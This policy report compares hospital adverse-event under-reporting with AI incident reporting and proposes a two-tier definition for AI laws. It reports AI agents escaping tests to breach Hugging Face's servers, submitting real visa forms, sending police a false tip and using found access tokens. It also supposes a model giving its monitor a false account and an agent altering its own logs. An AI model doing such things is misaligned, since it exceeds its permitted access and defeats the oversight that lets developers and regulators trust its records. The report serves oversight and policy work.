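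The repeat study of July 2025, which covered patients from October 2018, found that hospitals had captured at least 35% of harm events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), a companion memo, suggests this is an improvement on the first study's 14%. But the first study counted only events captured by incident reporting systems, while the second also counted those captured by other kinds of surveillance. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or through real-time patient monitoring (40%). So hospitals may have become better at looking for harm without their staff becoming more willing to report it. They were still no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones.

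Few of the captured events led to any change. HHS OIG had enough information on 48 of them, and hospitals had investigated 17 of those and made improvements after 11.

The companion memo also complicates the earlier finding that hospitals failed to report to states mainly because staff did not recognise events. State rules required reports of eight events that hospitals had already captured, but hospitals reported only one. Of the other seven, two contributed to deaths and two caused permanent harm. The numbers are small, and HHS OIG counted an event as unreported if the hospital didn't know whether it had sent a report. Still, better detection inside an organisation evidently does not guarantee that it will report what it finds to the authorities.

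Hospitals also reported only four of the nine captured infections that they had to disclose to a federal database. One hospital left out a bowel infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but HHS OIG's reviewers found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission.

HHS OIG recommended that Medicare have its hospital inspectors prioritize the rule requiring hospitals to track and reduce harm. OIG closed the recommendation in November 2025, though Medicare had not carried it out.

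### Matching reports against discharge data in New York

A state can check for missing reports more cheaply by comparing the reports it received with data that hospitals already send for another purpose. New York requires hospitals to report certain adverse events to a system called NYPORTS. Hospitals also send the state a record of every patient's diagnoses and treatment. If a record indicates a complication on the NYPORTS list but the hospital filed no report, someone can check the patient's chart.

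Two contractors made this comparison every year for the state's health department. According to the New York State Comptroller's audit of the system, *Maintaining Information on Adverse Patient Incidents at Hospitals and Clinics* (2004), they found 301 unreported events from 2001 and 2002. They would probably have found many more with a wider search. They checked only five of the 54 types of event, none of them among the 19 most serious, and for four of the five they looked at just 14 of the state's 263 hospitals. In nearly 29 months, the department sanctioned only two facilities for failing to report.

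One hospital's search suggests how many events New York State was missing. In early 2001 the state ordered hospitals to look for unreported events from the previous two years and let them report late without penalty. *Using administrative data to improve compliance with mandatory state event reporting* (2002) describes how a teaching hospital used diagnosis and procedure codes to pick out 5,500 of its 60,000 discharges. It had already reported 211 of these cases. Staff found 213 more reportable events in 560 reviews, so the hospital had originally reported only half of the known events. The true share was probably lower, because staff didn't review most of the 5,500 records.

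More than half of those reviews found nothing reportable, so a mismatch does not prove that a report is missing. Matching is still a good way to choose which charts to read, but it works only when coders have recorded the complication, and they often don't.

Reports across the state rose 62%, from 716 per 100,000 discharges in 1999 to 1,159 in 2001. State officials credited the increase to their pressure on hospitals.

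Reporting rates still differed widely between hospitals. The New York City Comptroller (2009) found that in 2006 one small hospital filed 111.3 reports per 10,000 discharges, while another of similar size in the same borough filed 6.0. The hospital with the highest rate in the state was a well-regarded academic centre. A state official who was shown some of these gaps replied that hospitals that report well are not bad hospitals.

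### How a ranking punishes the candid hospital

In an invented example, a regulator ranks hospitals by the number of harm events they report. Hospitals A and B are the same size and harm the same number of patients, but A reports half of its harm events and B reports a tenth, so A looks worse. An auditor then reads random charts at each hospital until they find 20 harm events, and checks how many of those the hospital had reported.

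| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm events | 100 | 100 |
| Reports filed | 50 | 10 |
| Harm events in the auditor's sample | 20 | 20 |
| Of those, already reported | 10 | 2 |
| Estimated capture rate | 50% | 10% |
| Estimated harm events (reports ÷ capture rate) | 100 | 100 |

By report count alone, A looks five times as dangerous as B. If the state inspects the hospitals with the most reports, A is inspected because it reported candidly, and B learns to keep its reports low. Suppose A then reduces its harm events to 80 and reports 75% of them. It files 60 reports, more than before, so it appears to be getting worse even though it became safer.

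The audit corrects the ranking, but only roughly. Only two of the 20 events sampled at B had been reported, so B's true capture rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%, and its ten reports could represent anywhere from about 30 harm events to several hundred. The sample is good evidence that B reports less fully than A, but a poor guide to how many patients B harmed. A regulator with a limited budget could therefore publish each hospital's capture rate beside its number of reports, and send inspectors to the hospitals with low rates.

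### What could serve as the chart for AI

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. The law relies on developers to disclose what they know and gives public bodies a role in verifying it. To verify that a developer has reported its incidents, an agency needs a record that the developer did not create for the agency.

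The nearest thing to a patient's chart is an agent's log, the automatic record of the commands it ran, the files it opened and the connections it made. Reviewers could search logs for triggers, such as:

- a connection to the internet from an isolated test environment;
- a password or key that the task did not call for;
- a gap in the log;
- a monitoring alert that staff dismissed.

The last of these would have led a reviewer to the alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed before the Hugging Face breach.

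The hospital method needs one large change to work for AI agents, because serious incidents are much rarer among agents than harm is in hospitals. Classen and colleagues found an adverse event in a third of the admissions they studied, so a hospital can learn enough from ten random charts every two weeks. A random sample of ten agent logs would almost never include a serious incident. Software would have to scan every log for triggers and pass suspicious logs to people. Those reviewers would also read a random sample of the remaining logs to see what the software had missed.

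Even a sample with no incidents doesn't rule out rare ones. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged logs and find no incidents, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. A company whose agents carry out ten million tasks a day could still be missing almost 10,000 incidents a day.

Logs may record that an agent copied a password but not why, and they rarely record what happened to people outside the company. An agent may also be able to alter its own log. A developer can guard against that by copying the log, as the agent works, to a system the agent cannot reach.

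Auditors can check for missing reports only if the logs still exist. HHS OIG could ask hospitals in 2023 about patients from October 2018 because the hospitals still had the charts. If a developer deletes its logs after 90 days, an annual auditor can examine only the last three months. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but the Omnibus postponed that requirement. SB 53 sets no minimum period for logs, and GovAI's brief recommends rules on which data developers must preserve. Keeping all logs for years would be expensive and would expose users' private data. A law could instead require developers to keep all logs for longer than the interval between audits, and to keep any that contain a trigger for several years.

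Illinois's annual audits could provide the reviewers, but hospital accreditation shows what such audits can miss. The organisations that accredit hospitals told HHS OIG, for its January 2012 report, that they focus on how a hospital uses information about events and would not normally investigate how it collects that information unless they saw signs of a problem. An AI auditor who confirms only that a developer has a reporting procedure would similarly fail to check whether the procedure catches incidents. A better audit would sample the logs, count the incidents and calculate how many the developer had reported. An annual audit may still find an incident a year late, so it can test a developer's candour but cannot provide early warning.

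Companies that suffer a breach hold records the developer does not control. Hugging Face, for example, could study the attack using records from its own servers. An agency could match such accounts against developers' reports, much as New York matches its two databases. But a company may not realise that its intruder was an AI agent, or know whose model it was. And if an agent escapes from a test without harming anyone outside, there is no breached company whose account the agency could check.

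Reports from the public will probably reveal less. New York's health department received about 2,000 complaints a year from patients and families, but six of its seven field offices found only 20 unreported events through complaints in nearly 29 months. Patients at least know that they were ill, whereas someone turned down for a loan may not know that software made the decision. Complaints are more useful for finding kinds of harm that the developer cannot see than for estimating how many incidents it failed to report.

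Employees can reveal things no outsider would find, such as managers switching off a log or overruling an engineer who wanted to report. They are the best source when a company knew about an event and kept quiet, but they help less when nobody thought of the event as an incident, which was the usual problem in hospitals.

Public databases, such as the volunteer-run AI Incident Database, mostly collect events that have already appeared in the news. An agency can search them for incidents missing from the reports it has received. It should not use them to compare companies, because a famous developer attracts more coverage for the same failure, and the databases contain very little about events that stayed within a company's own systems.

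### Who can change the definition, and how quickly

These checks may show that developers report everything the law requires but that the law requires too little, in which case someone has to change the definition. The National Quality Forum published editions of its list in 2002, 2006 and 2011, but the next did not appear until January 2026. Work on that edition began in 2023 and involved three expert panels and three rounds of public comment. The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum say it has five new events and 23 revised ones. They updated the document again in May 2026, including its entry on radiotherapy given in error, so small corrections can be quick.

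A new edition of the National Quality Forum's list does not automatically change what hospitals must report. The Forum tells hospitals that state law takes precedence over the list, so a state that wrote the 2011 events into its own rules may have to amend those rules. A drafter who refers to an outside list should say whether later editions apply automatically.

Revision can also weaken a definition, as it did in New York. In 2005 the state's health department dropped 22 of the 54 types of reportable event and in effect stopped enforcing five more. The New York City Comptroller notes that a panel of experts later rated several of the dropped types as more important than some that remained. The department could narrow its list quickly, and reports declined for events that hospitals were still causing.

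The definitions in the AI laws are harder to change. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident in Article 3(49), so the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act to change the definition. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III on its own authority, which would bring more systems under the reporting duty without changing what counts as a serious incident. It must also regularly assess its guidance on Article 73, and the draft guidance's "large scale" test for fundamental rights shows how much guidance can change what the definition means in practice. The Code of Practice is easier to revise because it is not legislation, but it binds only the companies that sign it.

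In California, New York and Illinois, the definition is set by statute, so an agency can explain it but not change it. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The requirement doesn't cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which the Hugging Face breach has already shown to be too narrow. If the legislature widens that definition in 2027, the change will ordinarily take effect in January 2028, about a year and a half after the breach, unless two-thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent.

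A legislature could shorten that delay by letting the agency add a named event temporarily, perhaps for two years, after which it would lapse unless legislators made it permanent. The time limit would give developers some protection against an agency that kept adding trivial events. Removing an event should be harder than adding one. The law could require the agency to first publish the number of reports it had received, an estimate of the capture rate and its reasons for the removal, because an event that nobody reports may have stopped happening, or everybody may have learned to leave it out.

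## Six AI events tested against each definition

Before changing a definition, a legislature can test the wording on specific events to see which it would cover. The table tests the EU's two duties and the three state laws against six events. Two of them happened in 2026, and the other four are hypothetical.

The comparison treats every duty as fully in force, although the New York and Illinois laws and the EU duty for high-risk systems have not yet taken practical effect. It also assumes that any frontier developer involved is large enough to be covered by the state laws and has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

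| Event | EU high-risk duty | EU general-purpose model duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (real) | No | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Visa applications on a live government site (real) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Theft of model weights, no known injury (hypothetical) | No | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Credit system that rejects one ethnic group (hypothetical) | Yes | Only if the system uses a covered model | No | No | No |
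| User's death after long chatbot conversations (hypothetical) | No | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Deception of monitoring during internal use (hypothetical) | No | Probably not | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

Only two of the 30 answers are a clear yes.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026, apparently without injuring anyone. The text of SB 53 in the AGORA archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes unsupervised cyberattacks among its catastrophic risks. But such an attack is reportable only if it does harm on a catastrophic scale, and this one did far less. The New York and Illinois definitions are similar enough to California's that the attack would not be reportable under them either.

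Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have adopted SB 1047, his earlier and broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York's original RAISE Act might have covered the breach as autonomous behaviour by a model, but only if there was evidence that it increased the risk of a disaster.

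In Europe, the code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit. But a developer that didn't want to report could rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing, because the model most involved was never on the market.

In America, the developer would argue that nobody was hurt and that the agents attacked a third party rather than deceiving their developer. That argument would hold under a severity rule, but not under a listed-event rule that requires a report whenever an AI agent enters a computer system without the owner's permission. The victim's server logs would help prove the entry. A precursor rule would have applied more than a month earlier, when the agents first reached the internet.

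### The visa applications

Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of the US application for a non-immigrant visa. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, as Hoefer describes. It did this 20 times, once in May and 19 times in August, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The department processed none of the applications, and an official said nobody had compromised its systems.

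Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. It published an account the next day, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It placed the case in a category of sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted, and rated the cases found so far as having "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request.

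None of the five duties applies. The border control entry in the EU's high-risk list covers software that officials use to examine travellers and applicants, but here the AI was the applicant. An incomplete form that nobody processed is also not one of the harms in Article 3(49).

SB 53 might not have required a report even if the visa applications had caused serious harm. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents only for frontier models, and encourages them to report those involving smaller models. Park's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's account, lists two models for the form cases: Claude Haiku 4.5 and an unreleased research model that was not at the frontier. It does not specify which model applied for the visas.

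The White House's demand for immediate disclosure may not fill the gap because, as Curi and colleagues point out, the White House did not say how it would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be.

A developer reluctant to report this event would say that a small model made a clerical mistake on a form that anyone can fill in. A severity rule would not require a report, since there was no harm. The listed event that would cover the Hugging Face breach does not cover this one, because the model did not have to get past any security to reach a public form. A precursor rule would cover it if it required notice whenever an agent acts outside the environment its operator had limited it to.

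Another of Anthropic's cases shows why a regulator might want that notice, even though filing a form on a live site can be harmless. In July a model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which could have misled the investigation. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and Hoefer reports that the police criticised the delay.

### Stolen weights with no injury

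In this hypothetical case, thieves copy the weights of a company's most capable model. The company confirms the theft within a day and finds no sign that anyone has used the model.

Only the EU code clearly requires a report. The EU's high-risk duty does not apply, and even if it did, its property damage category would not cover this event, because the company still has the original and can keep using it. California and New York require a report only after a death or injury. Illinois may do the same, but summaries of its definition conflict.

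The developer would object that it knows of no injury, and might add that a report could leak and tell other criminals that the weights are in circulation. The risk of a leak is a reason to keep the report confidential, as California does. If weight theft were a listed event with no injury condition, the developer would have to report it even without a known injury. The same is true under a precursor rule, since theft is itself a precursor. A severity rule would not require a report until someone was harmed.

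### A credit system that rejects one ethnic group

Suppose a bank's credit-scoring software rejects almost every applicant from one ethnic group, including people whose finances match those of applicants it accepts. Credit scoring is on the EU's high-risk list, and this discrimination breaches obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider therefore has to report it, even under the Commission's draft test, which covers only large-scale breaches.

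The provider would still have to report the incident even though a bank employee made the final decision. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that the draft uses a nearly identical case, a loan refused because of a wrong credit score, as an example of indirect causation. The general-purpose model duty would apply only if the software ran on a model with systemic risk. The state laws would not apply because they cover only bodily injury and catastrophic damage.

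The provider would argue that its software never sees anyone's ethnicity, and that the difference reflects income and past debts. This is hard to answer under the EU definition, because someone first has to establish that the provider or the bank broke the law. A listed event could use a numerical threshold instead. US employment guidelines from 1978 treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's. But a simple ratio would also cover lenders whose applicant groups differ in income, so a rule for credit should compare people with similar finances.

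A precursor rule could require a notice when the software fails a fairness test before release, but it would not require one from a provider that never ran the test.

### A death after long chatbot conversations

Suppose a man in distress talks to a general-purpose chatbot for several hours a day over three months and then takes his own life. The logs show that the chatbot repeatedly discouraged him from seeking help, although its developer's safety rules forbid this.

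A death is the clearest harm in the EU's definition of a serious incident, but the high-risk duty does not apply because a general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. The state laws do not apply either, because one death is far below their catastrophic scale and the developer never lost control of the model, which was only generating replies in a conversation. The EU code is the most likely to apply because it requires only a reasonable suspicion that the model led to a death.

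The developer would say, much as hospitals do, that the man was already ill and that nobody can prove the conversations caused his death. A severity rule overcomes this objection only if it does not require proof of cause.

Dropping the causation requirement entirely would make too many suicides reportable. Worldwide, about nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If a chatbot had 100 million typical users, roughly 9,000 of them would do so each year, regardless of what it said to them. A list could instead include a user's suicide only when the logs contain replies about self-harm that the developer's rules forbid. The National Quality Forum's list is a rough precedent because it includes suicide attempts by patients in a hospital's care. A precursor rule would help if the filter meant to block those replies had failed and the developer had noticed.

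### Deception of monitoring during internal use

In the last hypothetical case, a company's engineers use an unreleased model for their own work. The model gives a false account of some of that work to the software that monitors it. A week later an engineer notices, and the company finds no damage.

California's SB 53 covers internal use, and its fourth category was written for deception like this. The RAISE Act and SB 315 should lead to the same result. The EU duties probably do not apply, because the model is not on the market and caused none of the listed harms.

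The developer would argue that it caught the problem before the risk rose, or that the false account was an ordinary error, since language models often get things wrong. Neither argument would work against a listed event that covers any false entry a model makes in a monitoring record, whatever the reason. A severity rule would not cover this event because it caused no harm. A precursor rule based on how long a safeguard is out of service might also miss it, because the monitoring software was running all week.

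### A two-tier definition

The draft below is one way to combine the three kinds of rule. It would apply to every model a frontier developer trains, including small and unreleased ones, and to systems the EU classifies as high-risk.

The first tier requires a full report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one of these events has happened:

1. Someone copies a model's weights, or a model copies its own, to a place the developer has not authorised.
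2. An AI agent enters a computer system, or opens restricted data, without the owner's permission.
3. An AI model deletes, alters or falsifies a record that its developer uses to monitor it. Tests are exempt only if a dated plan named this behaviour in advance and the effects stayed inside the test.
4. An AI system does something nobody instructed, or gives an output that is wrong or that its provider's safety rules forbid, and a serious harm follows that this could have caused. Serious harm means a death, a hospital admission, the loss of an essential service to 50,000 customers for 12 hours, $1 million in property damage, or the refusal of credit, work or housing to 100 people from one ethnic or other protected group while similar applicants succeed.

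The second tier requires a short notice within seven days of learning that:

5. An AI agent has acted outside the environment, accounts or websites to which its operator had limited it.
6. A safeguard in the developer's published framework has failed a regular test or stopped working for four hours.

Items 1 to 3 require no proof of injury. Item 4 covers failures that nobody has foreseen. It uses the wording "could have caused" so that the provider has to report before anyone establishes the cause of the harm.

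A second-tier notice would give the date, the model, a few sentences on what happened and the location of the logs. The agency could ask for a full report or move an event between tiers, but it could not use the notice itself as evidence against the developer.

| Event | Existing duties that clearly apply | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | None | Full report, item 2 |
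| Visa applications | None | Short notice, item 5 |
| Stolen weights | EU general-purpose model duty | Full report, item 1 |
| Credit system | EU high-risk duty | Full report, item 4 |
| Death after chatbot conversations | None | Full report, item 4, once the provider learns of the death |
| Deception of monitoring | None | Full report, item 3 |

The draft would have made the most difference in the Hugging Face breach, because it would have required a brief report of the agents' escape in May, before the attack. It would have made much less difference in the visa case. Anthropic did not find the applications until late September, so a seven-day deadline would have expired in early October, around the time the company contacted the government anyway.

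In Europe, the draft changes only the deadline for the credit system. An American state that adopted the draft would have to regulate companies that its current frontier AI law doesn't cover, and it might reasonably leave those companies to lending regulators.

### What the extra reports might cost

Suppose a large developer has five first-tier events and 80 second-tier events a year. Eighty is roughly the number of losses of control that California's attorney general attributes to OpenAI. If a full report takes 200 hours of staff time and a notice takes three, including a lawyer's check, the developer would spend 1,240 hours a year on reporting, or $186,000 at $150 an hour.

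Finding the events could cost more. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes searching about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for signs of unauthorised access to outside systems. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. If each review cost five cents, the reviews alone would have cost $460,000.

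Five such developers would send the agency 25 full reports and 400 notices a year. If each report takes ten days of work and each notice takes one, that is 650 days a year, or about three analysts. These figures all rest on guesses about time and prices. They also leave out the many companies that supply high-risk systems, which could file far more reports under item 4.

The draft would also require full reports of some fairly minor events. Park describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis. The model exploited a flaw in the university's software to run its calculations there. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to request data directly. Both fall under item 2, like the Hugging Face breach, although Anthropic considers the cases in its October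 account much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed in the summer. The agency could move such cases to the second tier, but the company would already have done most of the work of preparing a full report.

### What a developer could still avoid

A company could most easily avoid reporting under this draft by not looking for incidents. TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that reporting duties begin when a company knows about an incident, and that finding out takes considerable resources. Even a company that looks can miss incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it discovered that it had overlooked some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. The draft would therefore work only alongside rules on keeping, searching and auditing logs.

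A developer could also set vaguer limits. Item 5 applies only if the operator had limited the agent to certain places, so an engineer who writes "complete the form" would have less to report than one who writes "use only the practice site". According to Park, Anthropic thinks clearer instructions on targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of its cases, but the draft would give developers a reason to leave those instructions out. To counter this, a drafter could treat any action on a live outside system during a test as out of bounds unless the test plan allowed it.

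The backstop has similar gaps. A chatbot company could relax its safety rules to forbid fewer replies, and a credit company could define "similar applicants" so narrowly that almost nobody qualifies. If the law required companies to file their rules and methods with the agency beforehand, they could not easily change them after an event.

### The case for a narrower duty

The strongest objection is that the draft would punish companies for searching for incidents. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, published what it found and briefed the White House, although none of the five duties required it to report the visa applications. It also turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it could check its security and monitoring. Under the draft, each discovery would start a deadline, with a fine for missing it. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to search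 less, and the public would learn less than it does now.

Supporters of a narrow duty could add that SB 53 already bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that chooses to publish has a legal reason to be accurate. Like the Frontier Model Forum, they would leave lesser events to voluntary disclosure.

The draft's protection for notices only partly answers this, because it does not cover full reports or bind private plaintiffs. Illinois has a similar gap. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that SB 315 creates no private right to sue and exempts some information from public records requests. A family could still sue a developer under other laws and demand its incident reports. A stronger answer would be to waive the fine for a late report when the company found the event through its own search and then reported it promptly.

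Voluntary searches can also find incidents late. Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). By then, at least one of Anthropic's own incidents was about six months old.
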